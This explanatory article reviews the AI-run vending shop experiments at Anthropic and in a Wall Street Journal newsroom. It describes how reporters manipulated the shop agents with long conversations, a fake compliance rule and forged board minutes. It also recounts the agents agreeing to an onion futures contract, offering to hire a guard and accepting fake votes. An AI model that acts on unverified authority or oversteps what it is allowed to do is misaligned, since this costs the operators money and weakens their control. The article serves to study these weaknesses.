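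If the price in January is $0.80, the engineer pays $320 for her onions and the shop pays her $60, so they cost her $260. If the price is $0.50, she pays $200 for the onions and $60 to the shop, which also comes to $260. Her cost is fixed, and the shop takes on all the risk of a price change without charging for it or handling any onions. The agents had treated a bet on onion prices as a way of buying in bulk, and Seymour suggested doing the same with other products. They also assumed that current quotes were a fair guide to January's price. An engineer who had reason to expect a shortage could have made money at the shop's expense.

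Another employee then told the agents that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 banned the deal. Seymour cancelled it and apologised for the "initial overreach". Anthropic agrees that the Act bans such contracts, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes the law as a ban on speculating on future onion prices.

The Act is narrower than that. Its current text, in the U.S. Code's *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts* (2024), bans contracts for future delivery of onions only if they are made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", which roughly means an organised exchange. The older wording, in the U.S. Code's *Violations, prohibition against dealings in onion futures; punishment* (1997), has the same limit. A private agreement between an employee and an office shop does not seem to fall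 under the Act. It may still have been illegal, because other rules on financial contracts could apply to a deal settled in cash. Seymour seems to have readily accepted both the contract and the legal objection to it.

In *Autonomous Organizations*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview recorded before the newsroom test, Petersson described a related weakness. He said a model will know that something is illegal if you ask it directly, but won't notice if you trick it into doing the same thing. Claude might well have brought up the Onion Futures Act if someone had asked it whether onion futures were legal, but the engineer asked it to agree to a contract for January at a price fixed in advance.

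### A security job at $10 an hour

A member of Anthropic's Education team told Claudius that several people had been taking items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way to identify them. It then asked that employee to become the shop's security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage.

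As far as Anthropic's account shows, Claudius had accepted the report without comparing its stock with its sales. It also assumed it could hire people, and offered $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down and said the job would have needed the CEO's approval anyway.

### The vote on the manager's name

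Before Seymour Cash started work, the founders asked Claudius to hold an election for the new manager's name. Someone suggested "Jimmy Apples" and told Claudius that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had agreed that every Apple employee was voting for it. Claudius added 164,000 votes and, as Petersson recalled to Latent Space, called this revolutionary for democracy. It had not checked whether the message came from Cook, whether anyone at Apple had voted, or whether Apple employees should have a vote.

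An employee named Mihir had suggested "Big Dawg". According to Anthropic, a colleague claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius believed this without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". By this point Claudius had lost track of what the vote was about, and it announced that Mihir had been elected actual CEO.

Accounts differ on how the human CEO's time in office ended. Petersson said he resigned the next day, while Anthropic says the people overseeing the project had to take control back. The Decoder reports that Claudius stripped Seymour of its power, but Seymour had not yet started the job.

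The election took up hundreds of messages in one Slack thread, and Claudius had to count the votes, decide who could vote and remember what the vote was about. A simple poll that allowed one vote per Slack account would have kept the 164,000 votes out of the count, however persuasive the person claiming them was.

In each of these episodes, a person stepped in before the mistake did much harm. One colleague knew about the onion law, another knew about the minimum wage, and somebody ended Mihir's term. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents still needed a lot of human support, partly to get them out of situations like these.

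### Three weeks in the newsroom

Anthropic's staff eventually did less red teaming, which means trying to find a system's weaknesses by deliberately making it fail. They had been testing Claudius for months, and an AI shopkeeper had come to seem normal. So Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try both the phase one and phase two setups in their newsroom.

The test lasted three weeks. Claudius began with $1,000 and needed human approval for its orders, but later could spend up to $80 at a time on its own. A person stocked the machine, which had no sensors to detect what people took, so Claudius had to rely on what people told it. The fullest account outside the Journal is Wilkins's Futurism article, *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*.

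The first version of Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7 for about a week. It was strict at first and told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then the Journal opened the Slack channel to about 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged about 140 messages with Claudius and persuaded it to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", a two-hour economic experiment in which everything in the machine was free.

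Rob Barry, the Journal's director of data journalism, got Claudius to keep giving away goods for longer. According to the Journal passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes, he told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero, although the rule was fake and breaking a real one would not have been a reason to give away snacks.

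Other journalists talked it into buying wine, a live betta fish and the PlayStation. The console costs far more than $80, so a person presumably approved that order. This would fit how Andon Labs handled approvals in the office. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the reviewers there were very lenient and mainly stopped extreme purchases, such as a $6,000 metal cube. They wanted to see what the agent would do, so their approval was a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

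The Journal reports that the first version of Claudius ended more than $1,000 in debt. If it started with $1,000, it lost about $2,000. Some press reports put the loss at just over $1,000, which would have left its balance near zero.

The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as its manager. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while the shop charged for its goods again. Then Long came back with forged company documents. One described the business as a public-benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) whose mission included fun for the Journal's employees. Fake minutes listed people in the Slack channel as board members and said the board had suspended all for-profit vending and Seymour's power to approve decisions.

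Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who resisted at first but accepted the board's decision after the two agents discussed it. Everything was then free again. As in the office, a person who had convinced Claudius had its support in dealing with the manager.

### Why one shop made money and the other failed

| | Office, phase two | Newsroom, version one | Newsroom, version two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour Cash |
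| Users | Anthropic staff in three cities | About 70 journalists | The same newsroom |
| Motives | Snacks and merchandise, with some tricks for fun | Free goods and a good story | Free goods and a good story |
| Duration | Several months | About a week | The rest of the three weeks |
| Result | Mostly profitable weeks | Free goods, more than $1,000 in the red | Paid sales for a while, then free goods |

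Sonnet 4.5 ran both the later office shop and the second newsroom version, so the model alone cannot explain the difference between them. A bigger difference is how much a single trick could cost. Suppose a shop buys 200 snacks a week for $1 each and sells them for $2 each, making $200. If five people each talk it out of $20, it still makes $100. But if one person persuades it to set every price to zero, it loses $200 on the same 200 snacks, and probably more because people take more when the food is free. The office tricks that Anthropic describes mostly affected one deal at a time, whereas Long and Barry changed the prices for everyone.

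The staff and the journalists also wanted different things from the shop. Many of Anthropic's staff just wanted a drink or a hat, and the keenest testers among them had been testing Claudius for months. The journalists were new to it, and they would get a better story if Claudius gave away a PlayStation than if it refused. Anthropic's staff had corrected Claudius about the onions, but the journalists had little reason to correct it when a colleague fooled it.

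The founders disagreed about which kind of customer is more typical. Petersson said that if nobody knew an AI was running the machine, the simulation would be a better guide than the shops at AI labs, where researchers treat the agent as a mascot and try to outwit it. Backlund thought people would mess with any agent they could chat to. Both may be right, since an ordinary vending machine has no chat window, and without one Long could not have proposed her economic experiment. But customers also used the chat to order the special items that became much of the shop's business.

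### Full context windows and missing guardrails

The Journal reported two explanations for the failure. One was that Claudius's context window had filled up, so its original instructions competed with a growing number of messages. The other was that the model had fewer guardrails than the public version of Claude.

Backlund's experience in the office supports some version of the first explanation. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Claudius usually resisted tricks that took one or two messages, but always ended up believing a story that someone had built up over ten or more. Long's 140 messages fit this pattern. Petersson told Fortune in 2026 that an agent does well with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once, and a channel with 70 journalists must have been closer to the second case.

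Long's conversation may not have filled the context window. If she and Claudius exchanged a total of 280 messages of 100 words each, that would be roughly 37,000 tokens, and Sonnet 3.7 could take in up to 200,000. Andon Labs may have set a lower limit, and other people's chats and search results would also have taken up space, so the window could still have been full. But Long may have succeeded simply because each message made the next one seem more reasonable. To test the two explanations separately, you could give one agent her messages in an otherwise empty window, and give another a short request after a lot of unrelated text.

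Some of the tricks were also short. The claim about Apple's employees took about two messages, and so did a plea from an employee who said he had lost his food stamps and wanted a free bag of chips. Barry's compliance rule seems to have worked quickly too, although Claudius had already been through a lot of other conversation by then. As with the forged board papers, Claudius had no reliable way to check who was speaking or what authority they had, and a larger context window would not have helped with that.

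The explanation about guardrails is weaker. Anthropic had added no new classifiers to catch tricks, and one that looked for forged documents or false claims of authority might have caught Long's papers. But a filter for dangerous requests would probably allow a request for free snacks, since giving them away harms only the shop. A minimum price in the checkout software would have been more useful, because it would have applied whatever Claudius believed.

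The choice of model may matter too. Andon Labs also ran a machine at xAI on that company's model, Grok, and Petersson found Grok harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its rules) than Claude. He said this was only an impression, and different people tried to trick each model.

### What the press made of it

Coverage of the newsroom test, in which the shop went bankrupt, appeared on the same day as Anthropic's report, which described a shop that had started to make money.

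Joanna Stern, the Journal columnist who led the test, discussed it on public radio. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) summed up the lesson as a warning not to rush to hire an AI for the job unless you want to lose a lot of money. Logan Graham of Anthropic saw "enormous progress" in the same three weeks and said he expected Claudius or a similar model to make people a lot of money one day. These views are compatible, since Stern was judging the shop as it was and Graham was comparing it with earlier versions. But the newsroom test gives Graham only modest support, because the second version held out for a while before Long beat it too.

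Wilkins was less patient and called the idea that an AI could make anyone a lot of money a fantasy. The article's headline says that Anthropic's "advanced new AI" went bankrupt after ordering a PlayStation and a live fish. The Journal reported that both purchases were made by the first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, the model from phase one. Wilkins also puts the purchases before Seymour stepped in, but introduces the two agents as if they had started together. The newer model did fail, but by accepting forged documents. Toohey's (2025) headline, *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, is better because social engineering (getting access or favours by deceiving people) describes what went wrong in both versions.

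The Decoder covered the office shop instead, leading with the profits and the agents' late-night conversations. It gave more credit to procedures and tools than to the manager. By February 2026, the shop was one episode in a much longer New Yorker profile by Lewis-Kraus, which described how Anthropic's researchers were trying to understand Claude. Stern left the Journal to start a media company, and Semafor's *Joanna Stern on how AI told her to quit* (2026) gives the vending machine as an example of the "stunts" she planned to continue.

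### Is it marketing?

Some online commenters dismissed the project as an advertisement. They thought everyone knew that people would outwit the machine, and that the funny failures made Claude seem goofy and lovable. FlowingData also assumed that Anthropic had known how the newsroom test would go.

The project clearly brought Anthropic attention, and the founders have said they choose projects partly because they sound fun. But Anthropic also published the losses, the onion contract and the figures that made its manager agent look bad, and it let reporters write about a test it did not control. Even if it expected the reporters to win, it could hardly have known they would do it with minutes of a fake board meeting.

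Anthropic's staff became less demanding customers, as the company itself says, and this probably improved the results of phase two, whatever the reason for it. Critics suspected that staff went easy on the shop to make the second phase look like a success. No evidence has come out that anyone told them to, and they were still trying to buy cheap gold and rig elections during phase two. The newsroom test is the best available evidence of how the newer setup handled people who had not grown bored, and the setup did much worse there.

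Andon Labs has its own conflict of interest, since the AI companies whose models it tests are also its customers. Petersson acknowledged this on The Cognitive Revolution. xAI had invited Andon Labs to present Vending-Bench at the launch of Grok 4, which had ranked first on the benchmark, and he doubted that xAI would have done so if Grok had finished fourth. His long-term solution was for the benchmark to become so standard that people would notice if a company left out its score. The Journal's reporters did not depend on Anthropic for business, but they had the opposite incentive, because a shop that ran smoothly at a small profit would not have made much of a story.
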